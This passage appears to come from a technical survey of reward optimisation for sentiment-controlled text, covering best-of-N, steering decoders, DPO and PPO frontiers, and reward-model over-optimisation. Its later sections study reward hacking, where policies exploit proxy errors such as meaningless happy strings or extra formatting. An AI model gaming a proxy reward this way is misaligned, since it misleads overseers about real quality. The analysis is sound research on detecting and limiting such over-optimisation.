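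The reward enters the formula only through F, which depends only on which texts score lower than y. Best-of-N therefore picks the same text whether the scores are probabilities or log odds. One extremely high score can't distort best-of-N either, because the margin by which a text wins doesn't affect how often it is chosen.

Best-of-N selects a rare text y with probability approximately N · F(y)^(N−1) · ρ(y), where F(y) is the text's quantile. This has the same form as the optimal policy for a KL penalty, ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β), with ln F(y) as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as β, so a larger N acts like a weaker penalty.

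For the original reward r, the two distributions usually differ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, without ties, they coincide exactly only if the rewards have a maximum and the share of samples below a given reward shrinks exponentially with that reward's distance from the maximum. The theorem doesn't cover the two-valued reward, which has ties, but the distributions do coincide in that case. For example, raising the share of positive samples from 40 to 87 per cent multiplies the odds of a positive sample by 10, and a penalised policy does the same when β = 1/ln 10, or about 0.43.

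### All values of N from one pool

One pool of M samples per prompt is enough to plot the expected reward of best-of-n for every n up to M. Any n samples from the pool are a fair run of best-of-n, so an experimenter can average the winning reward over all possible groups of n.

There is no need to list the groups. Sort the rewards from lowest to highest as r₁, …, r_M. The k-th reward wins if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members come from the k − 1 samples below it. The estimate is therefore

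Σ r_k · (k−1 choose n−1) / (M choose n), for k from n to M.

The four scores from the Billy Wilder example (0.03, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.98) form six pairs. The higher score is 0.98 in three pairs, 0.70 in two and 0.55 in one, so the best-of-2 estimate is (3 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.70 + 0.55)/6 = 0.815. The same four samples give 0.565 for n = 1, 0.91 for n = 3 and 0.98 for n = 4.

Averaged over many pools, this estimate equals the true expected reward. Drawing groups from the pool with replacement would make the estimate too low, because a group could then contain the same sample twice instead of two different ones.

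The method also works when one reward is used to select samples and another to grade them. The experimenter sorts the samples by the proxy reward and averages their ground-truth rewards with the same weights. The result is the average ground-truth reward of the samples the proxy would pick at each n.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a single pool in this way to study over-optimisation in small chat models. It draws 256 samples for each of 1,000 prompts and obtains an expected value for every n up to 256. Separate draws for every n would take 32,896 samples per prompt.

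The estimates are least reliable near the right-hand end of the curve. At n = 256 there is only one possible group, so each prompt contributes only its best sample. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so a curve can look smooth even when all of it is too high or too low.

### Steering while the text is being written

Best-of-N is inefficient when positive continuations are rare. If 1 per cent of continuations are positive, it takes about 230 samples to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one, and many of the failures may have been unpromising from their first few words. Blockwise best-of-N selects more often. The program chooses among several versions of the next stretch of text, then continues from the one it chose. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an N ten times smaller.

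Other methods adjust the probability of every token. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, start from the exact rule for writing only texts with a given attribute:

new probability of a token ∝ its old probability × the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if this token comes next.

Suppose "always" and "never" are equally probable as the next word, and 60 per cent of the continuations after "always" are positive, compared with 30 per cent after "never". The rule makes "always" twice as probable as "never". If a program could apply the rule exactly at every token, a single pass would produce the distribution that best-of-N on rounded scores approaches as N grows. In the example with 40 per cent positive continuations, that distribution would have a divergence of 0.916 nats and no failures.

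The second factor is hard to compute because it is an average over all possible ways of finishing the text. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

#### Reward-augmented decoding

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) train a small reward model to judge unfinished texts. They train GPT-2 Small on Amazon product reviews and then on SST-2 to predict, after every token, the label of the whole text. Errors late in the text count for more, because the first few words often reveal little about the final sentiment.

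The program takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and uses the reward model to score each result between 0 and 1. It multiplies each token's probability by e^(s × score), where s is the steering strength, and then samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities. At s = 30, scoring 0.1 higher than another token multiplies a token's relative probability by about 20. This rule is approximate because the multiplier is an adjustable exponential and the reward model learned from human reviews, which may continue differently from the language model's own texts.

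Deng and Raffel tested the method with GPT-2 Large on 2,500 negative and 5,000 neutral prompts from web pages, generating 25 continuations for each prompt. They used a separate classifier trained on SST-2 to count the positive continuations. They measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2-XL, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Setting | Positive after negative prompts | Positive after neutral prompts | Perplexity |
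|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.0% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| k = 20, s = 10 | 20.0% | 86.2% | 12.9 |
| k = 20, s = 30 | 43.9% | 94.8% | 16.7 |
| k = 20, s = 60 | 53.2% | 96.6% | 25.1 |
| k = 50, s = 30 | 52.3% | 95.4% | 25.0 |
| k = 50, s = 60 | 63.6% | 97.0% | 39.2 |

On the negative prompts, steering achieved more than selection could have. GPT-2 Large alone wrote almost no positive continuations of these prompts, so picking the best of its 25 samples would rarely have helped. Steering made up to 64 per cent of the continuations positive, although perplexity more than tripled at that setting.

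The advantage is much smaller on neutral prompts. Deng and Raffel estimate that with k = 20 the method uses 3.4 times as much compute as GPT-2 Large alone. Best-of-3 with a scorer of the same size would use about the same amount. If half of the continuations of every neutral prompt are positive and the scorer makes no mistakes, best-of-3 returns a positive one 87.5 per cent of the time and best-of-5 97 per cent of the time. These texts would also be ordinary samples from the reference model, without the high perplexity of strong steering.

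Considering more candidates isn't clearly worth the extra computation. Going from 20 to 50 candidates at s = 30 had nearly the same effect on sentiment and perplexity as keeping 20 candidates and doubling s, but it takes 2.5 times as many reward-model calls.

The relative increase in compute depends on the size of the language model. The reward model processes text from left to right and can store its earlier calculations, so each call only has to process one new token. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 20 such calls per token add about 3 per cent to the compute, while best-of-2 doubles it. However, Deng and Raffel tested the LLaMA models on reducing toxic language, not on sentiment.

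*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) reduces the k calls per token to one. Its reward model reads the text so far and predicts the scores of all possible next tokens at once, as a baseline for the text plus an adjustment for each token. Trained to imitate Deng and Raffel's reward model, it achieved a slightly better trade-off between positive sentiment and fluency than the original on the same sentiment task. It did slightly worse than the original when trained on the review labels alone.

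This shortcut limits how intricately a token's score can depend on the preceding text. The scores can be arranged in a table with one row for every possible beginning and one column for every next token. In the faster model's table, every row must be a combination of a limited number of basic patterns. Troshin and colleagues found that the slower model's table was already this simple on sentiment, so the shortcut lost nothing important. They also constructed a task that the faster model would fail, in which a surname is acceptable after one first name but not after another.

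#### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Reward-augmented decoding generates a single text and can't go back if that text starts to turn out badly. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several unfinished texts at once. It extends all of them, gives each a weight, and then resamples, so that texts with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

Computing the weights requires an estimate of how each text will end. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) learn a "twist function" that predicts the expected future value of the reward from an unfinished text. If one draft has reached "a complete waste" with an estimate of 0.05 and another "a wonderful" with an estimate of 0.8, and their weights are otherwise equal, resampling makes 16 times as many copies of the second on average.

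Zhao and colleagues report that the method is effective for generating reviews with varied sentiment. They also derive bounds for estimating the KL divergence, in both directions, between a sampler's output distribution and the target distribution. Experimenters can use these bounds to check whether a steering method produces the target distribution, which they can't determine from an average sentiment score.

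Running ten unfinished texts takes about as much language-model compute as best-of-10, and training and running the twist function take additional compute. The main risk is a loss of variety. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, after a few rounds a small number of texts can carry almost all the weight, and resampling then fills the pool with copies of them.

#### Semantic control with gradients

Ahmed and colleagues' own method, SConE, needs no training. For each of the ten most probable next tokens, it writes a rough draft of the rest of the text and revises it with a fast auxiliary model. A sentiment classifier scores the draft and supplies a gradient, which shows how the score would change if the words were slightly different. SConE uses the score and gradient to estimate the average score of many similar endings without writing them out. It then multiplies each token's probability by this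 estimate, as in the exact rule, except that the second factor is approximate.

The sentiment test used GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDb. The prompts were 600 review openings of two to eight words, half from positive reviews and half from negative ones. Each method produced ten outputs per opening and was compared with best-of-10. The same classifier that steered or selected the texts also graded them.

Ahmed and colleagues report a "sentiment probability", the share of openings for which at least nine of the ten outputs scored above 0.8. In their discussion, they give about 71 per cent for best-of-10 and roughly 85 per cent for SConE, but their results table lists 95.8 per cent for best-of-10 and 100 per cent for SConE.

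The table's best-of-10 figures are hard to believe. The table gives 95.5 per cent for unselected samples, whose average score is only 0.57. That is possible only if the column counts openings with at least one output above 0.8, a definition that also appears in the paper. But if 95.5 per cent of openings have such an output among ten, picking the best of the ten would give an average score of at least 0.76, and the table's best-of-10 average is 0.61. Somewhat different sampling settings in the best-of-10 runs could explain part of the gap, but the best-of-10 row looks more like results for unselected samples. The figures of 71 and 85 per cent are therefore more plausible, though they need confirmation.

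The same study's toxicity experiment supports the idea that steering helps most when the wanted attribute is rare. Ahmed and colleagues tried to make the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 write toxic text. With toxic prompts, best-of-10 succeeded 88 per cent of the time and SConE 99.5 per cent. With harmless prompts, the rates fell to 37 and 88 per cent.

In these comparisons, both methods produce the same number of outputs but use different amounts of compute. The following counts are for one finished continuation of 20 tokens.

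| Method | Texts from the language model | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 10, each on a finished text |
| Deng and Raffel, k = 20 | 1 | 400, each on one new token |
| Troshin and colleagues | 1 | 20, each on one new token |
| Zhao and colleagues, with 10 unfinished texts | 10 in parallel | Up to 200 estimates of future reward |
| SConE, 10 candidates | 1, plus a draft for every candidate | At least 200, each on a whole draft and with a gradient |

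With 200 classifier calls, an experimenter could instead run best-of-200. For a prompt where 5 per cent of continuations are positive, best-of-10 finds a positive one 40 per cent of the time and best-of-200 almost always does. But best-of-200 requires the language model to generate 200 full texts, which takes little compute with GPT-2 but a lot with a model hundreds of times larger. A comparison at equal compute could therefore favour selection on a small testbed and steering on a large model, even if both methods produced equally good texts.

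## Which method gains the most reward for a given change to the model?

A policy that completes every review with "a delight to watch." would get a high average reward from the sentiment classifier. A ranking by reward alone would put it near the top, although it can write only one sentence. The problem shows up in its KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model writes that sentence once in 20,000 continuations, the divergence is ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats.

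Researchers therefore plot average reward against KL divergence. They train several policies with each method, varying the penalty for moving away from the reference model, then sample new reviews from each policy and measure both quantities. Suppose three policies reach average rewards of 0.90 at 3 nats, 0.95 at 6 nats and 0.93 at 8 nats. The policy at 8 nats has moved further than the one at 6 nats and gets less reward, so we can discard it. We keep the other two because the one with the higher reward also has the higher divergence. The remaining points form the reward-KL frontier, or Pareto front, which approximates the highest average reward at each level of divergence.

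### The best possible trade-off

For a known reward, we can derive the best possible frontier without training anything. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation. For one prompt, let Z be the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's outputs, and define

π*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the penalised objective, we get

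E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖ρ) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. The other divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

The policy that maximizes the objective also lies on the frontier, because any policy with more reward and no more divergence would have a higher objective. Lowering β step by step therefore traces the whole frontier. The table shows part of it for the simplest case, in which half of the reference model's reviews are positive and the reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.

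| β | Positive reviews under π* | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.69 |

The first 23 percentage points require 0.11 nats, and the last 2 points require almost as much. The slope of the curve at any point is β.

Real text has too many possible continuations to compute Z by summing over all of them, so Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal curve in the mock-labeller experiment by reweighting samples from the reference model. We can do the same with the four Billy Wilder continuations, using log odds as the reward and β = 1.

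| Continuation | Log odds | Weight e^r | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a delight to watch." | 3.89 | 48.9 | 93.2% |
| "credited for a few fine spots, including Jack, a troubled driver" | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| "the director of this one." | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| "bad. he was not one for this film" | −3.48 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The plain average of the log odds is 0.37, and the weighted average, which estimates the optimal policy's reward, is 3.66. The weights also give the divergence, which is the weighted average of r/β minus the logarithm of the average weight, or 3.66 − 2.57 = 1.09 nats.

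Four samples are far too few to estimate the divergence. An estimate from n samples cannot exceed ln n, the value it takes when all the weight falls on one sample. An estimate of 8 nats therefore requires at least about 3,000 samples per prompt, and an accurate one requires many more.

### DPO and PPO on film reviews

DPO starts from the same formula for the optimal policy but reads it in the other direction. Any policy π is optimal for some reward, namely β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues insert this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where the constant cancels. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, the loss is

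−ln sigmoid(β ln(π(w)/ρ(w)) − β ln(π(l)/ρ(l))).

DPO training raises the probability of w relative to l and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. At β = 0.1, doubling the probability of w and halving that of l lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63, so with a small β the policy can change a lot before the training signal fades. DPO draws no new samples during training.

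Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with other methods on IMDb in 22 training runs, using GPT-2-large and their 150,000 simulated preference pairs. They ran PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They also tested two simpler methods, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred texts and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting of the pairs. Every 100 training steps, they sampled from each policy on test prompts and recorded its average reward and divergence.

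Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO both with a reward model learned from the pairs and with the classifier's own score, which is the true reward. For the true-reward runs, they used an off-the-shelf implementation and their own version, which rescaled the rewards and had better-tuned settings. DPO had the highest average reward at every level of divergence. They conclude that DPO's trade-off between reward and divergence "strictly dominates" PPO's, and that DPO's is better even when PPO has the true reward.

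No method can beat a policy that maximises the true reward perfectly, so PPO with the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. DPO had less information, since its pairs recorded only which text scored higher. Its lead is therefore evidence about how well the two algorithms optimise, and it fits Ziegler and colleagues' finding that PPO was still well below the estimated optimum after two million continuations. The experiment doesn't test whether DPO's lead holds outside sentiment. It also ran each DPO and PPO setting only once, so it can't show how much of the lead would remain with a different random seed.

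DPO's loss can also use functions other than the logistic. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose about 100 alternatives and selected among them by performance on dialogue. They kept IMDb sentiment generation as a test task, and report that their chosen loss, a blend of a logistic and an exponential function, matched or beat existing methods on test tasks of this kind.

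### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Amini and colleagues try to avoid the expense of drawing N samples for every output by training a policy whose single samples resemble the winners of best-of-N. Their method, variational best-of-N (vBoN), minimises the KL divergence of the policy from the best-of-N distribution. They also derive a simpler lower bound on this objective:

(N − 1) · E_π[ln F(y)] − KL(π‖ρ),

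where F(y) is the text's quantile, so ln F(y) replaces the original reward. In vBoN, N is only a setting, and raising it doesn't require more samples.

The extra work is estimating F, which Amini and colleagues do once, before using PPO to train the policy on the new objective. They drew up to 600 samples for each of 5,000 prompts, and a statistical test detected no difference between estimates from 250 and 600 samples on any prompt. Even 32 samples per prompt, which took ten minutes on one graphics processor, gave competitive results.

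"Variational Best-of-N Alignment" compares vBoN with DPO, with ordinary PPO on the classifier's probability, and with BoNBoN, which also imitates best-of-N but learns from the best and worst of N samples. It measures each policy's average reward and its win rate, the percentage of the policy's reviews that score higher than a review from the reference model. It then pools the points from the four trained methods and counts how many points on the front came from each.

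| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO has a much higher win rate than PPO but a much lower average reward. An example with two prompts shows how this can happen. After a cheerful opening, all of the reference model's continuations score between 0.97 and 0.99. After a neutral one, their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Policy A outranks 80 per cent of these continuations on both prompts. Policy B outranks about half of them on the cheerful prompt and 95 per cent on the neutral one. Across the two prompts, policy A has the higher win rate but the lower average reward.

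| | Score after cheerful opening | Score after neutral opening | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.986 | 0.80 | 0.893 | 80% |
| Policy B | 0.980 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 72.5% |

Policy A has the higher win rate and policy B the higher average reward. Moving up the ranking raises the win rate equally on both prompts, but adds almost no reward on the cheerful one. DPO learns from pairs in which a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.9, while PPO maximises the average probability and gains little from improving reviews that are already positive. Amini and colleagues suggest a similar cause, the contrastive form of DPO's loss, but don't test it.

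The average-reward result also conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which Rafailov and colleagues used the same measure and found DPO ahead of PPO throughout. Amini and colleagues used a smaller GPT-2, a different classifier and 60,000 pairs rather than 150,000, but neither study isolates the cause of the conflict. For now, the finding that DPO beats PPO on sentiment applies only to Rafailov and colleagues' set-up.

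A method can account for a large percentage of the front while covering only a narrow range of divergences, if it contributes many closely spaced points. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the method's lead, which could be 0.001 or 0.1. The cleanest comparison is between vBoN and PPO, because the same algorithm trains both and they differ mainly in the reward.

### Distance from the limit

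All of these comparisons rank methods against one another, so they can't show how much reward every method misses. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare methods with the optimal curve instead. They begin with an exact expression for the optimal policy's gain over the reference model:

E_π*[r] − E_ρ[r] = β · (KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*)).

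The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The proof starts from r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Averaging this over π* gives β · KL(π*‖ρ) + β ln Z, and averaging it over ρ gives −β · KL(ρ‖π*) + β ln Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives the result. In the example with half of the reviews positive and β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.328 and 0.434 nats, and β times their sum is 0.381, which matches the rise from 50 to 88.1 per cent.

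Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as a correction to the common rule that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The rule is exact when rewards follow a normal distribution, but a sentiment probability can't exceed 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the square-root bound on the gain is √(KL/2). In the same example, the bound is 0.405 at 0.328 nats, close to the true gain of 0.381, but at 0.69 nats it is 0.59, while the true gain is 0.5.

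The exact expression for the gain includes the optimal policy, which experimenters don't have. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the reference model, between the reward and the weight e^(r/β)/Z. Estimating this covariance from samples uses the same reweighting as the Billy Wilder table, so an experimenter can plot the limit on the gain before training anything.

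Their experiments cover two tasks, neither of which is sentiment. One is summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. The other is giving safe answers to harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset with Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. In both tasks, a learned reward model scores the outputs for both training and grading. They compared the limit with PPO, GRPO and best-of-N for N up to 10,000. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. They left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model.

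Best-of-N stayed close to the limit at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. The figures below are the largest gains on the safety task at any divergence up to 9.14 nats.

| | Largest reward gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 98% |
| Best of 13 GRPO runs | 2.12 | 77% |
| Best of 13 PPO runs | 2.08 | 75% |

Near the right-hand end of the curve, best-of-N agrees with the limit partly because of how Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the limit. They use a weighted average of the rewards of 10,000 samples per prompt, which can't exceed the highest of those rewards, and best-of-10,000 always obtains the highest. The finding is better supported at moderate divergences, because estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples are nearly the same there.

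They attribute the shortfall of PPO and GRPO to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning. Too little training could also explain at least part of it, since longer training closed most of PPO's gap in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment runs.

The limit applies when the same reward both guides and evaluates the policy. If a proxy reward guides the policy instead, the formula for π* multiplies each text's relative probability by an extra factor of e^(error/β), where the error is the proxy's score minus the true one. For an error of 1, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss of true reward at a rate of 1/√n, provided the models are right on average, since averaging can't remove an error that they all share.

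Such shared errors can arise even when every label is correct. Suppose annotators compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. A reward model can then fit every comparison and still score one whole group far too high, because no comparison pairs a refusal with a helpful answer.

### What can distort a frontier

An observed frontier depends on how thoroughly the experimenter searched for good settings. In the safety experiment, the listed settings of two PPO runs differ only in the learning rate, which was one millionth in one run and three millionths in the other. The largest gain was 1.91 at the lower rate and 0.92 at the higher rate. Amini and colleagues ran ordinary PPO with a software library's default settings, so its place on their frontiers may reflect those defaults more than PPO itself.

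Random variation raises a frontier too, because the frontier is made up of the best results, and some of those are partly luck. In the summarisation experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, five GRPO runs with identical settings had largest gains ranging from 0.249 to 0.277. A method with more runs or checkpoints has more chances of a lucky result. An experimenter can reduce this bias by choosing the frontier policies on one set of prompts and measuring them again on another.

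The divergences on the horizontal axis are hard to compare between experiments with different text lengths. Rafailov and colleagues add up the divergences at every token, so the total tends to grow with the length of the text. A total of eight nats is 0.33 nats per token over the 24 tokens that Ziegler and colleagues' policy writes, but it would be 0.17 over 48 tokens. The divergence also depends on the choice of reference. Ziegler and colleagues measure it from the language model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable words more likely.

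The vertical axis depends on the scale of the reward. If policy A's two reviews both score 0.98 and policy B's score 0.999 and 0.90, A has the higher average probability (0.98 against 0.95), but B has the higher average log odds (4.55 against 3.89). Switching from probabilities to log odds changes which policies are on the optimal frontier, whereas multiplying all rewards by a constant only changes the β at which each of those policies appears.

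The scale also affects how close best-of-N comes to the limit on sentiment. If the classifier gives all positive reviews nearly the same probability, choosing among them adds divergence but almost no reward. With unrounded scores, best-of-N would then fall visibly below the limit, even though it stayed close to the limit on summarisation and safety.

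## When does selecting from more samples make the result worse?

If best-of-N selects with the true reward, a larger N can't make the result worse on average. With a proxy reward, every extra sample is also another chance to draw a review that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation begins when overrated reviews are selected so often that the true reward levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

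### Selecting for error

We can write the proxy score of a review as its true reward plus an error. Suppose that among the reference model's reviews the true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors follow the same distribution independently. The average error of a random review is then zero, but the average error of a winner isn't, because a positive error helps a review to win. For a review with proxy score s,

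expected true reward = s · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of the winner's score is error.

| N | Winner's proxy score | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Errors of this kind make selection less effective, and the proxy increasingly overstates the quality of the winner, but the true reward still rises with every extra sample. The true reward can fall only if the texts at the very top of the proxy's ranking are worse than the ones just below them.

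Suppose half of the continuations are dull, 49 per cent are good, and 1 per cent are meaningless strings of happy words. The true reward is 1 for a good continuation and 0 otherwise. The reward model gives dull continuations 0, good ones 0.9 and happy strings 1. Best-of-N returns a happy string whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, and returns a good continuation with probability 0.99^N − 0.5^N.

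| N | Good texts returned | Happy strings returned | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 89.8% | 3.9% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 91.9% | 7.7% | 0.90 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.95 |
| 256 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.99 |

The true reward peaks at N = 6, where 92.6 per cent of the texts are good. The proxy reward does not reveal the decline after that. Testing the reward model on random pairs would not reveal it either, because the model misorders fewer than 1 pair in 100. If only 1 continuation in 10,000 were a happy string, best-of-256 would return a happy string 2.5 per cent of the time, and it would take about 6,900 samples to raise that to 50 per cent. A reward model that works well at N = 16 may therefore fail at a much larger N.

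### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the mock-labeller design on general instructions instead of sentiment. Their ground truth was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, against each proxy by best-of-N or by PPO.

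With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in ground-truth reward under best-of-N followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 1,400.

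Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the results accurately. An accurate prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. However, the formula can't hold for every N on sentiment tasks, because it lets the true reward fall without limit, and the true reward there is a probability, which can't go below 0.

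They suggest that independent noise, as in the normal example, lowers α, while β comes mainly from errors on texts unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More preference pairs also helped, but below about 2,000 pairs even the large reward models were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same pairs instead of one didn't improve the result, but training for one pass over four times as many pairs did. Gao and colleagues also compared the usual policy with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

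For PPO, the formula was R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d). PPO moved much further from the reference model than best-of-N for the same gain in proxy reward, so the true reward rose and fell at larger divergences. The two methods looked much more alike when the true reward was plotted against the proxy reward, though PPO peaked at a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare over-optimisation between methods.

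They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, although they warn this may depend on the training settings.

### How much of the gain is real

A rise in proxy reward can be partly false without the true reward falling. Wang and colleagues measure the false fraction as 1 − (gain in true reward)/(gain in proxy reward). It is 0 if the whole gain is real, and it exceeds 1 only if the true reward has dropped below its starting point. In the normal example, it is 0.5 at every N.

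In their small chat models, the share under best-of-64 depended heavily on the amount of preference data.

| Preference pairs for the reward model | Share of the best-of-64 proxy gain that was false |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 |
| 80,000 | 0.17 |

These values are averages over nine combinations of policy and reward model. With 80,000 pairs, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation came with a true gain of about 0.83. Using a policy and reward model from the same family of language models changed the share by less than 0.03.

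Reinforcement learning produced more false gain. After 600 training steps, between 41 and 66 per cent of the proxy gain was false, but the true reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and in a single exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the true reward fell further than in runs with stronger ones.

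Training can also create errors that are unlikely to appear under selection. For one combination of policy and reward model, Wang and colleagues removed headings, lists and similar formatting from the outputs and scored them again. This formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the false gain by the end of reinforcement learning, but none of it under best-of-N, because selection can only choose among texts the reference model already writes.

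### Choosing less strictly

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-N, the true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It also proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the selection strength that maximizes the true reward.

Soft best-of-N weakens selection by drawing one sample from the pool with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), instead of always returning the top sample. In the happy-string example with N = 256, soft best-of-N with λ = 0.1 returns a good text about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary best-of-N. A good text scores only 0.1 less than a happy string, so each good text is 37 per cent as likely to be drawn as each happy string, and the pool contains about 49 times as many good texts as happy strings.

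The benefit depends on the value of λ. At λ = 1 the program picks too many dull texts, and only 70 per cent of its outputs are good. At λ = 0.01 it behaves almost like ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune requires some information about the true reward to find a good value, and this is hard to get outside a testbed.

### Where the proxy makes its mistakes

As N grows, an imperfect proxy can make the true reward rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An error that is the same for every text leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how the outcome depends on which texts the proxy overrates. Its example has five possible outputs and two proxies, and it involves no language model, so the results are exact.

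| Output | Probability under the reference model | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates outputs d and e, which are rare. Proxy B overrates output a, which is the most common and the worst. Best-of-N then has the following expected true reward.

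| N | Selecting with proxy A | Selecting with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.354 | 0.000 |
| 256 | 0.183 | 0.000 |

With proxy A, a small pool of samples usually lacks output e and often lacks output d, so best-of-N mostly picks the better of the common outputs. Once N is large enough that the pool regularly contains e, the true reward falls towards 0.1. With proxy B, the overrated output makes up half of all samples, so selection lowers the true reward from N = 2 onwards.

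Proxy B is also much easier to detect. It misorders 79 per cent of random pairs of different outputs, compared with 6 per cent for proxy A. B would therefore fail an ordinary accuracy test, and A would probably pass. But a reward model that is accurate on most prompts can still pass while behaving like B on a few, and on those prompts even a small N would be too large.

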